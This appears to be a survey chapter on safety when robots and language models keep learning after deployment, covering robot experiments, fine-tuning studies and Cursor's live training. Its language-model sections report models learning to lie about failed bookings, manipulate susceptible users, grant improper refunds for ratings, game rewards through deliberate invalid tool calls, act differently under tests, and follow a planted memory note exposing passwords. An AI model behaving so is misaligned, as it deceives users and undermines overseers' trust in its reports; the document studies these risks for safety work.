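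In another test on the half-cheetah, the researchers added the cost penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The total cost was 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But all the averages and standard deviations they report for this version are identical to those of PPO+EWC, which has no penalty. A more likely explanation is that a recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't change with the parameters, so adding it to the loss doesn't affect how training updates them.

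### Why violations rise when the task changes

Safety violations tended to increase just after a change, even though the safety rule stayed the same. For example, the half-cheetah's speed limit is 3.21 metres per second whether or not it has a back leg.

This is probably because these policies do not store the speed limit itself. A policy turns sensor readings into motor commands, and training only ensures that those commands keep the robot below the limit under the training conditions. When the robot loses a leg, the same commands produce a different speed, and the learner detects this only when the robot exceeds the limit again.

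Forgetting can make this worse. CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button. CPO had never practised reaching the button without hitting the mug, so this first rise need not involve forgetting. But its cost rose sharply again when the button task returned later, which suggests that it had forgotten what it learned the first time. Safe EWC avoided both sharp rises but completed far fewer tasks. A shield keeps the rule outside the policy, so further training would not erase it, but the shield's designers would have to include missing legs in its model.

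In the experiment, the learner received a signal when each task changed, which made the problem easier than it would be in use. EWC needs this signal to save its parameters at the right time. If a wheel wears down over a year, there is no obvious moment to save them, as there would be if a robot lost a leg. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect. Their safety limits also apply only on average, and they leave absolute limits, such as those for controlling a rocket engine, as an open problem.

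### Making simulator training robust

A physical robot that makes ten decisions a second would need almost 28 hours to complete a million steps, and it would break its limits for some of that time. Developers therefore do most of the training in a simulator and try to make the resulting policy robust.

One way to make a simulator more accurate is system identification, in which engineers measure the real machine and set the simulator to match. For one of their simulators in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the joint forces of a simulated and a real robot arm and set the simulated joints' stiffness to 10 and damping to 20. Such measurements become outdated as the machine wears or the temperature changes.

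Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact measurements by training the policy in many different simulators. Before each attempt, the software draws the simulator's settings, ξ, at random from a range, and training looks for the policy that solves

maximise E over ξ of (expected return in the simulator with settings ξ)

In their main training, Josifovski and colleagues varied stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000 and added 20% noise to the arm's observations. If the real arm's properties fall within that range, the policy has a good chance of working on it.

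The drawback is that a policy trained for many conditions may not work very well in any of them. A delivery robot trained on surfaces from dry concrete to ice has to brake early on all of them if it can't tell which one it is on. If ice is rare in the simulator, training may instead favour a faster robot that occasionally slides into people, because the objective is to maximise average performance.

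Two well-known controllers were trained robustly enough in simulation to work without learning after deployment. In 2020, researchers at Google and the balloon company Loon tested a policy that kept stratospheric balloons near a target by moving them up or down to catch different winds. They had trained it on past wind data with random variations, and it flew over the Pacific for weeks. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a policy to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. The plasma lasts only a few seconds, so conditions have little time to diverge from the simulation.

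The winds over the Pacific changed from day to day. A frozen policy can respond to changes that it can observe and that its training covered. *VLRLA* (2026) takes this further. Its robot policy has fixed parameters, but the policy's input includes a history of its own observations, actions and rewards, and its success rate improves as that history grows. If the robot keeps the history from one job to the next, it is learning after deployment, and a regulator who checks only whether the parameters have changed won't notice.

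### Adapting a real robot arm

A third way to deal with the sim-to-real gap is to continue training on the real machine, which brings back the problems of exploration and forgetting. Josifovski and colleagues studied both problems on a KUKA robot arm. In the first task, the arm moved two joints to reach a target and stay there. The closer it was to the target, the more reward it received. If either joint reached its safety limit, the attempt ended with a penalty.

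The researchers first trained the policy on four targets in a randomised simulator, with 200 updates of 64 attempts each. They then continued training it on the real arm, one target at a time, and lowered the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value. The arm had 100 attempts at each target, each lasting at most ten seconds, for a total of at most 17 minutes per target.

The study compared five strategies, with five random seeds each. The first kept the policy frozen. The other four continued to learn, from the reward alone or from both reward and cost, each with and without EWC to hold the policy near its simulator-trained version.

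Even the frozen policy was unsafe for some targets, where it ran the arm into its joint limits. Learning from the reward alone made this worse. The arm got slightly better at approaching the current target, but it learned to speed up and overshoot, and it did not recover. EWC did not prevent this.

The two strategies that also learned from cost stayed, on average, within the limit from the simulator and adapted to the stricter one. They did so partly by slowing down near a target, or by not approaching a target that was close to a joint limit. Without EWC, the policy adapted quickly to each new target but got worse at the others. The strategy with EWC adapted more slowly, but it was the only one that beat the frozen policy on reward and cost combined over all four targets. However, where the simulator-trained policy was already unsafe, EWC delayed the arm's return to safe behaviour by holding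 it near that policy.

In a second task, the arm had to pick up a five-centimetre box from a stand without hitting the stand or its own joint limits. The researchers again trained the policy in a simulator and then gave it 100 attempts on the real arm with the box in one position. Its success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and its average cost fell to zero. These percentages are weak evidence of how much the adaptation helped, because with only five seeds they may represent one and three successful grasps.

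Violations were also fairly harmless in the box task, because the software stopped the arm ten degrees before its joints' mechanical limits. A delivery robot near a pedestrian could not safely break a rule while it learned. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that changes to the real arm stay within the range covered by the randomised simulator, and their method cannot detect when this assumption fails.

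### Robots that learn on the job

Much of the recent work on learning from real use starts with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Developers first train it on human demonstrations, so it already behaves mostly sensibly and needs less exploration than one that begins with random movements.

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained such a model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots attempted a task many times while people labelled each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. The researchers then retrained the model on all the data collected. For making espresso and folding varied laundry, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for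 13 hours straight, and another folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption.

Training on the box task relied heavily on people, who could intervene in 360 attempts per round, while the robot made another 600 alone. The first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes completed per hour, which doubled only after the second round. A developer who tested each version before release could have held back the first one, whereas a robot that updated itself at a customer's factory would have worked more slowly there until the second round.

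The model that the paper's subtitle says "learns from experience" is retrained periodically. The researchers collect a batch of data, retrain the model and repeat. Each time, they start from the original pre-trained model and train it on all the data so far, because they found this useful for avoiding drift. A robot that keeps updating its current parameters lacks this simple safeguard against gradually losing old skills.

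Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) comes closer to learning during use. The large model stays frozen while two small networks learn on the robot, with hundreds of updates a second. One adjusts the movements that the large model proposes, and training discourages large adjustments. In a test of plugging in a network cable, the median attempt took 66 time steps after training, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a human operating the robot remotely. Training used only 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours in total because of resets and other overhead.

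Practice took up one-eighth of the time in that experiment, and much of the rest presumably went on putting the cable back, which is easy to do. Experiments with resets provide little evidence about the irreversible failures that make exploration dangerous, such as a collision on a street.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, consider free exploration on real robots far too costly and human corrections indispensable. Their method, developed at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, also leaves the large model frozen and trains a small policy to adjust its movements. A second network predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement. The policy has to stay close to people's corrections where those are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. The table compares the method's results with those from the researchers' own tests of the frozen model and of Physical Intelligence's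 method, which they call RLT, using the same amount of training data.

| Task | Success: frozen model | Success: RLT | Success: BEE | Human intervention rate: RLT | Human intervention rate: BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% | 23% | 12% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% | 62% | 17% |
| Aligning a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% | 85% | 65% |

On the charger task, RLT did much worse than the frozen model it started from and needed about three times as much data to reach 97%. A customer whose robot learned this way might see it get worse for some time before it improved. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by switching off exploration at deployment, so their robots learn in the real world only before release.

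A fleet can gather experience faster than a single robot. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) connected 16 two-armed AgiBot robots to one shared policy and updated that policy while the robots worked. Their tasks included restocking groceries, making tea and mixing cocktails. The robots' average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice with occasional human intervention.

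*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends this to 96 robots. People correct the robots during an initial phase, and after that they only label the outcomes and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the software searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet and trains the shared policy more heavily on what those robots did. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The highest success rate on any of the five tasks was 99.2%. The researchers measured these rates on two robots that had contributed no training data, which makes them more convincing.

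But each rate comes from only 120 trials, so a 99.2% success rate means one failure. By the calculation used earlier for delivery robots, the true failure rate on that task could be as high as almost 4%. Phone packaging had two failures, so its true failure rate could be about 5%. This may be acceptable for packaging, but a robot working near people would need a far lower rate of serious failures, and 120 trials are too few to show that a robot meets that standard.

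The 96-robot run also had a fault somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about one per robot every 35 hours if all the robots ran the whole time. Faults accounted for only 1.3% of total robot time, because the other robots continued while one recovered. This figure measures lost time, not damage, and a fault that takes a minute to fix may have broken something. Researchers in this area mainly measure success, speed and human effort. In the espresso test, for example, spilling the coffee and running out of time both count simply as failures.

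These experiments mostly show robots improving at tasks that stay the same. A few hours of practice cannot show whether a learner adapts to changes over months and years, or whether it forgets how to drive on snow during the summer. The experiments also put few bystanders at risk, because most of the people around the robots are operators who know the robots are learning and can step in.

Records from commercial use are somewhat longer, but they come from the companies themselves. Physical Intelligence published an account by its partner Ultra, whose robots use a Physical Intelligence model to package real customer orders. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people took over for about 17 minutes in eight hours. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began to let other companies retrain its models on their own data and run them on their own robots.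 The company that changes a policy may therefore not be the one that originally tested it.

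## Experiments and arguments about language models that keep changing

When a government institute tests a language model before release, its findings apply to the fixed version it tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that such findings stop being valid if the model keeps learning from its users. The post compares current tests to a driving test for a car that modifies itself afterwards.

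Its main example is an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, has little ability to exploit security flaws and writes secure code by default. After release, it updates its parameters whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Six months of these updates could make the test results wrong in several ways. CodeBot might get better at exploiting security flaws because researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. If users who object to refusals usually have a good reason, it would learn to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them than with ordinary users.

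All of this is conjecture, since the post reports no experiments, and it describes continual learning at scale as still some way off for frontier models. But CodeBot resembles Cursor Tab, which already trains on programmers' responses to its suggestions. The same basic argument applied to the delivery robots, whose earlier trips were weak evidence of how they would behave with updated software. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly a test result loses its value, and most of the relevant ones concern refusals.

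### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples were harmless and commonly used, though harmful examples did more damage.

A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on only 100 harmless examples. Even with the examples that conflicted least with the earlier safety training, the resulting models complied with more than 52% of harmful requests.

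Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, studied something closer to a model that keeps learning. They trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers tried all six orders. They tested the models on 240 harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. On average, the share of harmful requests that Llama complied with rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, and Mistral's rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. Neither model returned to its starting level in any order.

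The same examples did more damage to a model that had already changed. The science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 percentage points when they came first, but by 13 points in one order and 22 in another when they came last. A developer therefore can't test a batch of training data once and assume it will be equally safe for every later version.

Llama's rate rose by 22.9 points even when the researchers trained it only on code, in three batches totalling 5,000 examples. This supports the idea that a coding assistant's refusals could weaken, although nobody in this experiment pushed back against a refusal. The training may simply have strengthened the models' tendency to do what they were asked. Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous also fell, from 72.4% to 12.3%, which users would probably have considered an improvement.

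The size of the effect varies widely between models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Google's Gemma 2 in the same six orders, and it went from 2.1% to only 8.5%. All three models are small, and a company training a frontier model can mix safety examples into every round, so these percentages are weak evidence of how fast a commercial assistant would change.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weaker refusals does harmful things when someone asks for them. Emergent misalignment is a broader change, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues first found this by training on material such as insecure code. In the paper's own test, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the share of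 misaligned answers to other questions from zero to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, but researchers still disagree about its cause. The paper criticises tests that measure a model only after fine-tuning, because they don't separate new faults from those the model already had. Its benchmark compares each model with its version before fine-tuning and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

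Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from fine-tuning is much greater on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected by looking at the network's internal activity before the fine-tuning. That might eventually let a developer check an update before making it.

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose the bad examples. A deployed system wouldn't normally receive a dataset of only insecure code. But programmers often accept code because it runs, so a CodeBot that learned from the code they accepted could collect many insecure examples without anyone noticing.

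### Learning from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a language model is rewarded for users' approval. They had Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

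In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds.

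Most real users would presumably not reward bad advice about drugs, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while still giving the others appropriate advice. The hints were probably clearer than they would be in real life, because the researchers had another model write descriptions implying that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

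An ordinary safety test could easily miss this. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would expect to find two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. This resembles CodeBot learning to recognise a test, except that the model in the experiment had learned to tell users apart. The tests missed the problem because they didn't resemble conversations with susceptible users.

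Attempts to prevent the manipulation worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

### Agents that learn from their own work

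An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Some agents improve themselves by storing lessons from earlier tasks or by training on data they generate. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects the agents' safety.

One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarised the strategies that worked. When given those summaries, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. It produced the harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%. In the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded, so the drop in refusals was larger than the rise in harmful code.

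In another test, a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating, and started to offer refunds to get good ratings. This is reward hacking during deployment, and a single highly rated refund was enough to start it. Each check used only ten test questions, so the timing is more informative than the exact rates.

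Safety declined more gradually in models that trained their own parameters. Shao and colleagues followed two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen through 200 steps of training on coding problems that the models had set themselves. The models' safety declined throughout, although nothing in the problems was openly harmful.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, separated the effect of memory from the effect of a changing environment. They ran an email agent on the real mailbox of an employee at the energy company Enron, and violations increased as the company approached collapse. But violations also increased for an agent without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive.

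The researchers therefore kept the test questions the same and changed only the memory. They had AI office assistants work through simulated tasks for a medical practice and a university registrar, and saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions. They then asked the assistants the same 40 questions with each saved copy, without adding the questions to memory. They counted a violation only if the assistant answered the same question safely when it had no memory. Across eight memory designs, violations generally rose as memory grew. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that kept mainly recent material stayed between 10% and 20%. A typical user would see much lower rates, because the researchers chose questions likely to cause violations. On randomly chosen questions, violations were rarer but also rose as memory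 grew.

No attacker was involved, and the stored information was often harmless by itself. In one case, an assistant had summarised two colleagues' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When another employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents a stored note describing a routine task that would expose passwords, and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of unrelated, harmless work. The more of this text there was, the more often the agents followed the note. Claude Opus 4.6 was affected least. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in two of 20 tests on one software platform and six of 20 on another. No agent pointed out the danger. Some of the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured may therefore have come from the amount of stored text rather than from what the agent had learned.

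### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT. Given a new text, SEAL writes notes on its implications and fine-tunes itself on them. It then answers questions about the text without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones. Its accuracy after studying a text rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, higher than with notes written by the larger model GPT-4.1.

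In a second test, SEAL chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. After it had learned how to make these choices, 72.5% of its attempts led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. The evaluation used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had selected ones that a small model could solve with the right training.

SEAL also showed catastrophic forgetting, performing worse on earlier texts as it made more changes to itself. This is unsurprising, because the reward depended on how well the model handled the new text and included no penalty for losing old knowledge. A system that rewards itself only for learning new material would likewise not be penalized for losing its refusals or other safety training, unless someone made preserving them part of the reward.

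### Three routes to changed goals

The experiments so far measured behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways an agent's goals might change.

One route is that developers lose control of the training data. Before release they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work it is given. The post compares this to people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how long things take. This route has the most evidence of the three, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie about bookings for much the same reason.

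Another is reflection. An agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where these aims conflict. It might settle the conflict by ranking one aim above the others, or by replacing them all with a simpler principle. A chatbot without lasting memory loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but an agent that saves it may apply it to everything it does later. The post reports no experiment in which this happened, and acknowledges that several other researchers have different views on what would trigger it.

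Goals might also spread through shared memory. Several coding agents on one project may already read the same file of notes, so if one writes down a bad lesson, the others can pick it up. According to the post, a goal of gaining influence would be especially likely to spread, because it gives an agent a motive to pass it on. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) provides some experimental support for the more general concern. In its artificial test settings, rule-breaking strategies spread from one agent to others, and models that started out well aligned drifted towards unaligned behaviour.

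The severity of these risks depends on the kind of update. The post calls updates bounded if they can't take the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and legible if people can read what it has learned. A short text file of notes is bounded and legible, and a developer can delete it, while unlimited changes to the parameters are usually neither. Many cases fall in between, such as a text memory too long for anyone to read.

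One drawback of storing memory as text is that an agent can copy itself more easily if everything it has learned is in ordinary files. Reviewers can also miss a problem in memory they can read. A reviewer could have read every word of the severance summary without expecting it to lead to a promise.

According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public. They might still use such agents internally for difficult research and release a tested copy from time to time. The public would then get only periodic updates, while the system that kept learning, and its risks, stayed inside the company.

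### When learning helps

Learning after deployment can also make a model safer. If an agent misbehaves in a situation that its developer didn't foresee, the developer can correct it within days instead of waiting for the next release, though this doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible. Readable memories give a monitor more to inspect than a single conversation does, and an honest agent can explain its actions better if it remembers them. The LessWrong post lists these benefits but cautions that a method that teaches skills well may not work as well for values.

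Stronger evidence comes from comparisons of training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on rewards for answers it produces itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each method on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then checked its older skills with six standard tests. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but the model kept nearly all its old abilities after reinforcement learning and forgot much more after supervised fine-tuning.

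The researchers explain this by how far each method moves the model from its original version. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to a question from the new task, and p(y) is the probability after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer. The original model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and the wrong answer 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, so the model might end up at 84%, 14% and 2%, a divergence of about 0.58. If the supplied examples all happen to use B, supervised fine-tuning might lead to 2%, 96% and 2%. The model is right 98% of the time in both cases, but the divergence after supervised fine-tuning is about 2.6.

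In the language model tests, this distance accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. It accounted for 96% in a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could work out the ideal training examples. Supervised training on those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on how close the model stays to the original, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep it close.

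In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and also attributed it to training on the model's own answers. Wolfe's *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* summarises a study in which a model learned seven image-based tasks one after another. Reinforcement learning did about as well as training on all seven at once, while supervised fine-tuning ended with an average accuracy of 54%.

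This is good news for retaining skills, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested things like general knowledge and programming, not refusals of harmful requests. Remembering old behaviour also doesn't protect against a bad reward. The model that Williams and colleagues studied also learned from its own conversations. It kept giving good advice to most users while it learned to manipulate the rest, which made the manipulation harder to find.

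### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The Oxford post proposes that a learning model should stay within a measurable distance of the version its developer tested, and that the developer should retest it if it drifts too far. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold safety behaviour. "None of these are fully developed," it concludes, but researchers have tested some of the components.

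Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried two ways to keep the model refusing harmful requests as it learned the three jobs. Both mixed 500 extra requests into the training for each job, 350 of them harmful. The first method trained the model to refuse the harmful requests and answer the others. The second used a penalty to keep the model's predictions on the extra requests close to the original model's, which is a mild form of drift limit. The table shows the averages over three of the six possible job orders. The harmless requests are ones that sound dangerous.

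| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No safeguard | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Practising suitable replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Staying near the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
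| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Keeping the models close to their original versions prevented most of the change, but Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests because its original version had done so. A drift limit is therefore useful only if the tested version was acceptable. Practising replies made both models much safer but led Mistral to refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. The models learned the three jobs about equally well in every case, so a company that tracked only job performance would not have noticed these differences.

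A penalty discourages drift but doesn't forbid it. *STABLE* (2025) comes closer to a limit by adding a gate to SEAL. The gate checks each change before it takes effect and rejects or shrinks any that would cause too much forgetting. It is meant to protect earlier knowledge, but a similar gate could check refusals. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) does something similar during fine-tuning. It continually estimates how unsafe the model is becoming and restricts updates accordingly. Goel reports that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters stayed safe and still learned their tasks.

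*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between an agent's memory and a trusted record of the facts. This could detect errors that build up as the agent summarises its own summaries, but it wouldn't detect the agent revealing accurate information to the wrong person.

It is also unclear what a drift limit should measure. The Oxford post suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one such measure, a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and an alarm based on it would have gone off for the safer of two Mistral models. In the model that stayed near the original, the pattern was almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. In the one that had practised suitable replies, similarity fell to 0.718, but the model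 answered only 1%.

Separating safety behaviour from the parts of a model that learn has worked in at least one experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a small set of internal patterns linked to the persona a model adopts, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made almost no difference. The result is impressive, but it covers one known problem, and a developer using the method in a deployed system would have to know in advance which patterns to block.

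Logs have helped researchers find the cause of a failure, as when Shao and colleagues traced the service agent's collapse to one refund. They are less useful for preventing failures if each entry looks harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that filters for toxic content miss harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, so it scores each training example by the damage it does to the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also selects examples by their effect on the parameters. But in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, choosing the 100 least conflicting examples reduced the damage without preventing it.

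Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office. Judging by their figures, roughly half of its alarms in the medical practice and six in ten at the registrar's office were false. That many false alarms may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without its memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) also checks memories as an agent retrieves them, but its tests concern memories planted by attackers.

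None of these studies tested a complete re-evaluation trigger, in which a working system that crosses a limit stops learning until it passes its tests again, but the experiments suggest that retesting after a fixed amount of learning would be unreliable. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of safety as rapid and dependent on the task, rather than smooth. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless examples. Harmful answers increased little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. A developer who scheduled the next test by extrapolating from the early results would have tested too late.

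Testing after every update would be safer. One concern in the Oxford post is that a model tested continually would learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by testing saved copies that could not store the questions. A developer could likewise test a copy of a model with its parameters frozen, so this objection seems the easier one to answer.

The size of the test is a harder problem. By the 3/n rule, a model that gives no harmful answer to 240 requests could still answer up to 1.25% of similar requests harmfully. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 requests with no harmful answers. Repeating that test after every update would take about 36,000 answers a day for a model that updated every two hours. Even these would reveal little about how the model treats the 2% of users who are easiest to manipulate, unless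 the test included people like them.

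## Records from systems in service

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates a language model called Composer several times a day and tests each new version before releasing it. Composer is an agent that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Composer learns from its users.

One cycle takes about five hours. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and the next cycle uses interactions with it.

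Cursor works this fast partly because training goes better when the data come from the version being trained. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Composer is a borderline case between periodic retraining and learning after deployment. Every version passes a separate check, but five hours leaves people little time to review it. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the tests cover refusals of harmful requests or the security of the code.

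Cursor measured the benefit with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users over the same period. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delay by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The figures also measure satisfaction more than quality, since a programmer who overlooks a security flaw will keep the edit that contains it.

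### Reward hacking in Composer

Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded attempt couldn't lower its reward. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, attempting the task earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

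Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

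Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in a simulator, because the model can exploit every step between a user's reaction and the final reward. They think it is also harder for the model to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score.

Both of Cursor's examples support the first claim, since in each the model exploited a flaw in how the company turned interactions into rewards. They support the second less strongly. Users presumably noticed when a broken tool call ruined a task, but their reactions couldn't correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring, which engineers can also do in a simulator.

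The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. Real users are good at exposing tricks that annoy them but much worse at exposing tricks that please them. For example, the model that Williams and colleagues trained earned good ratings by inventing successful bookings. In coding, the equivalent might be a program that appears to work but hides an error. Cursor found two hacks, but we can't tell from those how many it missed.

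Training on real users' computers removes one opportunity for a model to cheat, because there is no fake environment for it to detect and exploit. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, and then tries tricks that raise its reward there.

Cursor nevertheless starts training in simulated environments. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, explains in the same interview that a simulator lets the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times so that training can compare the attempts, whereas a real user provides only one. Failed attempts also do less harm in a simulator, where they waste some computing time instead of spoiling somebody's work. Cassano adds that people wouldn't use a bad model, so it would get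 no feedback to learn from. Live training therefore improves a model that has already learned its main skills elsewhere.

### Learning when to make no suggestion

Cursor's older product, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

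0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to stay silent when a suggestion's chance of success is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors. Doing nothing earns zero here too, but this time the designers want the model to choose it.

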